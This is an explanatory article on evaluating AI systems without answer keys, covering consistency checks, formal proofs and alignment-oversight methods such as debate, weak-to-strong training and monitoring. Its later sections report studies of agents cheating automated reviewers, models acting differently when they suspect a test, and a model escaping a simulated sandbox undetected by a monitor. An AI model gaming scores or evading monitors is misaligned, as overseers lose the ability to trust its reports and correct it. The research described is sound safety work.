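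More time and expertise should also help. GDPval's graders are specialists who spend over an hour on each comparison, so they are probably much harder to mislead than someone with three minutes. But their preferences alone don't show how much of a new model's higher win rate comes from more accurate work. To find out, evaluators would have to plant known errors in some deliverables and count how many the graders catch.

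## Finding errors without an answer key

When experts can't judge a model's answers and no outcome will settle them soon, evaluators can still run a consistency check, comparing the answers to find ones that contradict one another. At least one of those must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose individual outputs are hard to verify.

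### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening. When asked separately, it gives the event a 50% chance of not happening. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

Consistency checks can reveal errors even when the true probability is unknown. For example, one forecast might give an event a probability of 0.7 while a second gives a probability of 0.5 to the event not happening. If the true probability of the event is q, the first forecast is too high by 0.7 − q and the second by 0.5 − (1 − q). These errors add up to 0.2 whatever q is, so at least one forecast must be too high by 10 percentage points or more. If q is 0.6, both are 10 points too high. If q is 0.7, the first is right and the second is 20 points too high.

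This is only a minimum. If the true probability is 5%, the first forecast is 65 points too high, but the contradiction does not show that the error is that large.

The contradiction also shows how to improve the forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Changing them to 60% and 40% lowers their average Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 if the event happens, and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it doesn't.

Other checks use inequalities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also assign Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

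### Chess positions with the same value

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, searching 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers used four checks:

- **Board transformations:** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value.
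- **Position mirroring:** Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White doesn't change the value for the player to move.
- **Forced moves:** If a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change the value.
- **Recommended moves:** Playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change Leela's evaluation.

This table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

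| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, and it means that at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more. Board transformations produced about 180 such cases, but there were more chances to find them because the researchers compared several versions of each position and recorded the largest difference.

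Some contradictions would have lost Leela the game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But random sampling missed many failures. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, 0.05% of the differences found by random sampling were above 0.5. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions to make the contradiction larger, raised that share to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

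Stockfish also failed all four checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes later work in which Stockfish became much more consistent as it searched deeper. For each position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth.

The collapse of KataGo's estimated chance of winning in the cyclic attack is a similar contradiction. A position's true value already assumes the opponent's best reply, so the opponent's move can't make it worse for KataGo. Either the earlier estimate was wrong or KataGo had just played a losing move without detecting the mistake. Anyone can see this from the estimates alone, even if they can't judge the position.

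### Language models and rotated boards

Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the six answered without a reasoning step. The models received positions as lines of text and gave evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

All six models failed badly when the researchers rotated pawnless positions by 180 degrees. The two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, for at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. The models also refused to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, nearly always because they classified the position as illegal. In 818 cases they reported that one side had more than one king, though every position had exactly one king of each colour.

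These errors suggest that the models misread the text rather than misjudged the positions. Rotation rearranges the line of text much more than a left-right reflection does. On reflected boards, the best model evaluated 76% of pairs consistently.

An average can hide such failures. DeepSeek Chat has a better average difference on rotated boards than GPT-5.1, but its average covers only 32 of the 500 pairs because the calculation leaves out refusals and claims of forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to 366 pairs, so its average includes most of its failures. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs.

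The researchers asked for each evaluation only once, so random variation between answers may explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain kings that weren't on the board.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

Chess has exact solvers for some positions, but long-range forecasts have no ground truth for years. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 a set of 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

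| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The two probabilities add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | Sports records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

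The rows aren't directly comparable. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 already counts as strong. For opposites, the sum of the probabilities has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2 to count as strong.

Asking the same question four times produced less than 20% as many strong contradictions as rewording it did, so randomness was not the main cause. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates can't be used to estimate the rates for current models.

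For legal decisions, there may be no ground truth, since judges disagree and nobody can observe whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse.

They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed its prediction. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, it reversed half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

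The bail check relies on the principle that a worse record should never help a suspect, rather than on arithmetic. Few people would reject that principle, but checks on more complicated legal questions would need premises that lawyers might dispute.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether more consistent models also forecast better. It used ten checks on questions whose outcomes the researchers knew but the models did not.

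Their main measure is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. In the example with 70% and 50%, a bettor could sell the model a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way.

Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate market in which prices change as people trade. If a is the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

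−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 70% and 50%, this is about 0.043. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total 10 points away from 100%, but they give about 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more when a probability is close to 0% or 100%.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting websites. Fluri and colleagues used a much more lenient threshold when they tested GPT-4, so this doesn't mean that o1-mini was less consistent.

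The best predictor of accuracy was a check on conditional forecasts. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and the stock market has a 40% chance of crashing if that party wins, then the chance of both must be 20%. Contradictions on this check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites, and at 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to be slightly less accurate.

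Some of this correlation arises because better models tend to do better at everything. But models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check adds information. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues don't assume that the relationship will hold for future models.

### Consistent and wrong

A system can pass every check and still be wrong. A chess engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. A forecaster who always said 50% would pass the checks on opposites and rewording. KataGo's estimate of White's chances in puzzle C.3 stayed low, although White had a winning position.

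Training a model to pass consistency checks could remove contradictions without making its answers more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. If the model gave a 70% chance that an event would happen and a 50% chance that it wouldn't, the forecaster would settle on about 60% and 40%. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

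Removing the contradiction in the first example was certain to lower the average Brier score, but only slightly. For forecasts that add up to 1.1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0025, which is easy to miss among the much larger errors that the two forecasts share.

Fluri and colleagues got a similar result by changing their instructions to GPT-4. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

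Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping some checks out of training or having another model search for new contradictions. Even if these methods find no errors, some may remain.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can verify that an answer is right. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules and a few axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any reader can follow it.

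Finding errors without an answer key matters now that AI systems produce proofs faster than people can study them. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians may take years to understand some of the recent solutions, but he accepts them as correct.

Proofs that have not been formalised are less reliable. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, which it had not formalised, after someone found a sign error.

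### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to combine blocks of the matrices so that doubling n multiplies the work by only 7, which takes about n^2.81 operations.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reports that people had lowered the upper bound to 2.371177 by 2026.

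Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Aaronson often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in it, though he saw no strong argument either way. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4. In October 2026 they showed that it is at most 9/4, and Pass and others soon found their own proofs of this upper bound. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.76 in the long run, rather than by 4.

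Suppose a benchmark in early 2026 had included a question on the value of ω, with an answer key based on expert opinion. The answer in the key would probably have been 2, and a model that answered 9/4 would have been marked wrong. A majority vote among experts would not have helped, because they shared the same belief. Careful designers would have left the question out as unsolved, but then the benchmark could not have given a model credit for solving it.

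Consistency checks would not have exposed the error either, because an answer of 2 fit the proven bounds, which put the exponent between 2 and 2.371177.

### Reading the formal statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose the definition of ω had accidentally required a program to calculate only one entry of the matrix product. One entry takes about 2n operations, so Lean would have accepted a valid proof that the exponent is 1, even though the proof would not have been about matrix multiplication.

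Reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader had to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The statement for ω is also short. According to Maier, it does the following:

1. It defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, and counts each operation as one unit.
2. It requires the outputs to equal the matrix product exactly.
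3. It defines the exponent as the lowest achievable growth rate.
4. It states that this exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic.

Maier also found that the Lean version differs from the paper in two ways. It doesn't allow division, though Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. It also leaves out the paper's minimum number of operations for each n, so a reader who cites that minimum is relying on the written argument alone.

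The kernel could contain a bug, so it helps to use more than one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the proof of more than 250,000 lines and running it through two separately written checkers. Both accepted it, with no missing steps and only Lean's standard axioms.

OpenAI's paper also implies a minimum size for circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. A formal statement that every such circuit must be large would be true but worthless if the definitions accidentally allowed no such circuit. To rule this out, Go Check Yourself constructed a working circuit in Lean and proved that it does the task.

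Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI had not noticed this result about circuits. Two outside mathematicians recognised after publication that it answered a question open since the 1970s.

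## Alignment evaluation when the model knows more than its evaluator

Alignment evaluation tries to establish whether an AI system does what its developers intend. No program can confirm this the way a proof checker can confirm a theorem. Unlike capability tests, which measure what a system can do, alignment tests measure what it does when it has a choice, including when nobody is watching. For instance, an agent that can delete an embarrassing test result should leave it alone, even if nobody would notice the deletion.

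Alignment evaluations usually rely on human ratings because honesty and helpfulness have no formal definition that a program could apply, though people can often recognise them. Developers usually adjust AI judges to agree with people, so scores from these judges also depend on human judgement.

Evaluators may be unable to judge a model's work. A reviewer who can't follow a 10,000-line program can't tell whether it contains a hidden flaw, and training a model on such a reviewer's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Better reviewers would not solve this second problem, because they would never see the harmful behaviour, and more realistic tests would not help a reviewer who can't follow the work.

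Researchers study the judging problem by recreating it with questions whose answers they already know. They hide the answers from the evaluators and measure how often a method of supervision leads the evaluators to the right one. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise a system whose work they could not assess unaided.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such experiment in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. For medical questions, the groups could be laypeople and doctors. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the answers. If the non-experts' answers are nearly as good as the experts' own, the supervision method worked.

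Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022 for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done unaided, although the method was only ordinary conversation.

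Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. As models overtake specialists in more fields, researchers have to handicap the non-experts or find another source of correct answers.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

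Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge only has time to look up one of them. One debater gives the right total and the other a wrong one. The judge asks both for the subtotal of each half. The liar's subtotals have to add up to the wrong total, so at least one of them is wrong, and the debaters disagree about that half. The judge splits that half in two and repeats the question. After ten rounds the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up.

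Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to make the idea of debate precise. A judge with a feasible amount of computing time can check the answer to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes the problem of deciding which player can force a win from a given Hex position on a board of any size.

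Real debaters and judges are not perfect, so debate had to be tested in experiments. In the original paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which six. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models.

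| Experiment | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | No debate | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | No debate | 48% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A persuasive model can mislead people when it seeks their approval unopposed, but here each debater had an opponent with a reason to point out its errors.

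Other results were less encouraging. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that reading one short argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, and it beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information but less ability, as in mathematics and logic questions, the comparison with the judge alone gave mixed results.

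The difference between lacking information and lacking skill matters because most of debate's successes come from experiments that hide a text from the judge. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it, but a judge who is bad at mathematics may not understand the decisive step of a proof even when a debater points to it. A person supervising a much more capable system would lack both information and skill.

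Debate also has a theoretical weakness, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that must contain a mistake, but neither debater can find it. The halving method then fails because the honest debater doesn't know which half to dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces rules that let an honest debater win without using much more computation than the opponent, provided that the argument meets certain stability conditions. It is not yet known whether arguments about real research meet those conditions.

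### Weak-to-strong training

OpenAI's Collin Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers train a weak model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. The weak model labels new examples and makes mistakes.
3. A stronger model, the student, trains on those flawed labels.
4. The researchers train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which shows how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

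Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than the weak model, and 1 means the flawed labels did not lower its accuracy. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get 20% of the questions wrong.

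A student can do better than its teacher because it learned a great deal before training on the teacher's labels. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the simplest pattern in the labels is the correct one, and the student may already know it. If the mistakes are systematic, the student can learn them instead, as the model in the earlier example learned all of the key-writer's errors.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The task closest to alignment training was predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. On that task, ordinary training on the weaker model's labels closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on ground-truth labels.

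By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results, and reports that they outperformed human researchers on the problem. Nine agents worked in parallel, starting from a baseline that people had tuned. According to Anthropic, they reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

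The student in that experiment learned without correct labels, but the agents used PGR scores, which depend on those labels, to see whether each idea had worked. A person supervising a superhuman system without such labels could use the finished method but could not repeat the search that produced it.

### How oversight scales with the capability gap

A supervisor that can oversee a slightly stronger model may fail against a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast oversight deteriorates by treating it as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past the overseer. The four games were debate, Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify secret killers), a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and a wargame.

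Each model received separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading, which were compared with its general rating from Chatbot Arena. In each game, the ratings rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, although very weak models could not play at all, and beyond a certain point more ability made no difference. The difficulty of oversight therefore depends on the slopes of these lines as well as the gap in general ability between the overseer and the evader. If each extra point of general ability adds more to evading than to overseeing, oversight gets harder as both models improve, even if the gap stays the same.

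Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. Smaller steps are safer individually, but every step has to succeed. Five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. These are their estimates of the chance that oversight succeeds across a total gap of 400 general Elo points:

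| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

In an ordinary contest, the Elo formula gives a player 400 points behind an expected score of about 9%. The overseers in the last three games did little better. The estimates also fell as the models being overseen got stronger.

These games are small stand-ins for real supervision, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about any current system. A Chatbot Arena rating is also a human-relative measure of ability. The more durable result is that the form of oversight made a large difference, with debate succeeding about five times as often as the search for a backdoor.

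### Automated alignment researchers

If people can't keep up with stronger models, AI systems might do some of the alignment research. Two studies from August 2026 reached very different conclusions about how ready these systems are to do it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. The agents tried to repair small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up an idea, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score.

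The score is like PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect result. A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a safety benchmark would have closed half of the gap. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score 0. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

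The best methods worked for all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on larger models. In an early test closer to the situation that laboratories expect to face, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

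To set a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the humans.

The agents had an advantage in the comparison because they could try again after each score, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still appear about 5 points better than it was. That can't explain a 65-point difference on deception, but the chance to try again may explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat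 the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

Agents working towards a score may also try to cheat. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents disguised banned training data to get it past an automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

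### TASTE

The ten failures already had benchmarks, but much alignment research has none. Researchers must decide whether an experiment is worth running before they run it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that decision as experienced researchers would.

The test drew on 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least 2 points apart. That researcher's preference became the answer key for the pair.

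The final test has 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the answer key an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest.

Even that 60% may be partly luck. A judge who picked at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if none had any ability at the task, the best would still be expected to score about 60%. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved in the same way when it rated proposals one at a time. But those tests used the same pairs, so they don't independently confirm the result.

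The other 18 models, including the weakest at about 41%, all scored within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, a score below about 40% is unlikely to be bad luck. A model that reliably scored below 40% would be detecting something the experts care about but choosing the opposite, so reversing its answers would make it useful.

### What a low score means when the key is expert opinion

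TASTE has no ground truth, since nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which ones succeeded. A low score could therefore reflect poor judgement by the model or by the experts.

The agreement rate puts some limits on this. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is really better, and that experts make independent errors. The same calculation as for GDPval's graders gives each expert an accuracy of about 87%. A perfect judge would score 87%, and a model that scored 60% could be right at most 73% of the time, even if it was right every time the key was wrong. On these assumptions, the model is clearly worse than the experts.

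The conclusion changes if experts share mistakes, because shared mistakes raise their agreement without making them right. A model that scores 60% would be better than the key only if the key were wrong on more than 20% of the pairs. This is possible because the researchers came from one small field, may favour the same fashionable topics, and spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

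Some of the models' failures are real even if the experts made mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, an inconsistency that can be detected without an answer key. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same prompt, though there were only 18 such pairs.

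The selection of pairs is another reason for caution. The 77% applies to pairs where one expert saw a large difference, but a laboratory using an AI system to choose its research projects would also face all the other pairs. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same prompt, so for most pairs expert opinion could hardly serve as an answer key.

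Running both projects in a sample of pairs and comparing the results would give a better answer key. This would be expensive, and people would still have to judge which result was more valuable, but they would be judging finished research instead of plans.

### Does success with a known key carry over?

Scalable oversight experiments are useful only if a method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them. The best evidence that methods carry over in this way is that the automated researchers' methods reduced failures on a benchmark that was not used to develop them. A method that keeps working on new tests has probably changed more than the model's answers to the old ones. The range of tests matters, though, because Chen and colleagues found that the improvement did not generalise when the agents used only one benchmark.

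But researchers can test transfer only on questions whose answers someone can check. Burns and colleagues identified two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The strong model may already have seen good human answers to the test questions in its training data, but no such answers exist for questions beyond human ability. Human errors may also be easier for a strong model to learn than a small model's errors, which would make it more likely to copy the mistakes of human supervisors.

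*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what could happen if laboratories relied on AI agents for the parts of alignment research that are hard to check. Even without trying to sabotage anything, the agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents noticed. The laboratory would then train and release a more capable model, falsely believing it was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because the laboratory would know it had failed.

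KataGo's hidden weakness shows that such an error can go unnoticed despite good results against strong opponents. Once an adversary found the attack, anyone could see that KataGo had lost, but when research is hard to check, the result of a successful attack might be mistaken for good research.

It is reasonable to trust automated researchers more where a failure is easy to recognise and several independent benchmarks measure it. TASTE gives little reason to extend that trust to choosing research directions. An intermediate case is a failure that people would recognise but have not yet seen because it is new or very rare. Chen and colleagues note that without a benchmark their agents would have nothing to work towards, and suggest training models to predict which failures the next generation of systems is likely to have.

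### How often models suspect a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves similarly in tests and in use. This may not hold if the model detects that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to supervise are getting weaker. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*

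A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it, and the 96% figure doesn't show how the model would have behaved otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail a narrower measure that Anthropic used. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states looked for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The investigator found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. The audit would make a model look safer than it is if the model became more careful, and less safe if it played along with an obviously artificial scenario.

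### When suspicion changes behaviour

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect directly with a small experiment. The test environment tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, and peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the line was much more explicit than the clues in an ordinary test.

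A simple calculation shows how far such an effect could distort an evaluation. Suppose that a model takes shortcuts 7% of the time when it thinks its behaviour is being tested and 34% of the time otherwise. If it thinks so in 96% of test runs, the test will report:

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

A user whose work gave no sign of a test would see more than four times as many shortcuts. (The 96% comes from a different model and measures only what that model considered, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for either one.)

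OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, acting as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the evaluation's purpose.

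In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised the rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered the rate. For instance, an agent that thinks a safety test is a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would have respected in real work.

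These results are compatible with peralice's. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour announced a test and also said that the test measured behaviour, which is close to stating the correct purpose. A model's belief about the purpose may therefore matter more than whether it detects a test. If so, the 96% figure alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2's results were too good or too bad. Evaluators would also need to know what the model thought they were looking for.

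One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates the environments where companies deploy models. It works with Petri, the auditing program that Chen and colleagues also used. Another remedy is to vary what the model believes and measure the effect, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This works only for beliefs that an instruction can change, and a model that is good at recognising tests may not believe what it is told.

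### Watching models in use

Observing a model in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes this as one of three approaches, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. But real use produces far too much activity for people to read, so developers commonly assign another AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning.

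*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect these unwritten steps.

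AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

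AISI knew whether each attempt in the sandbox experiment had succeeded, but in ordinary use nobody knows how many violations a monitor has missed. Fewer alarms could mean that a model is behaving better or that it has become harder to monitor. Planting known violations, like planting known errors in work for graders, would help to distinguish these two cases, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already thought of.
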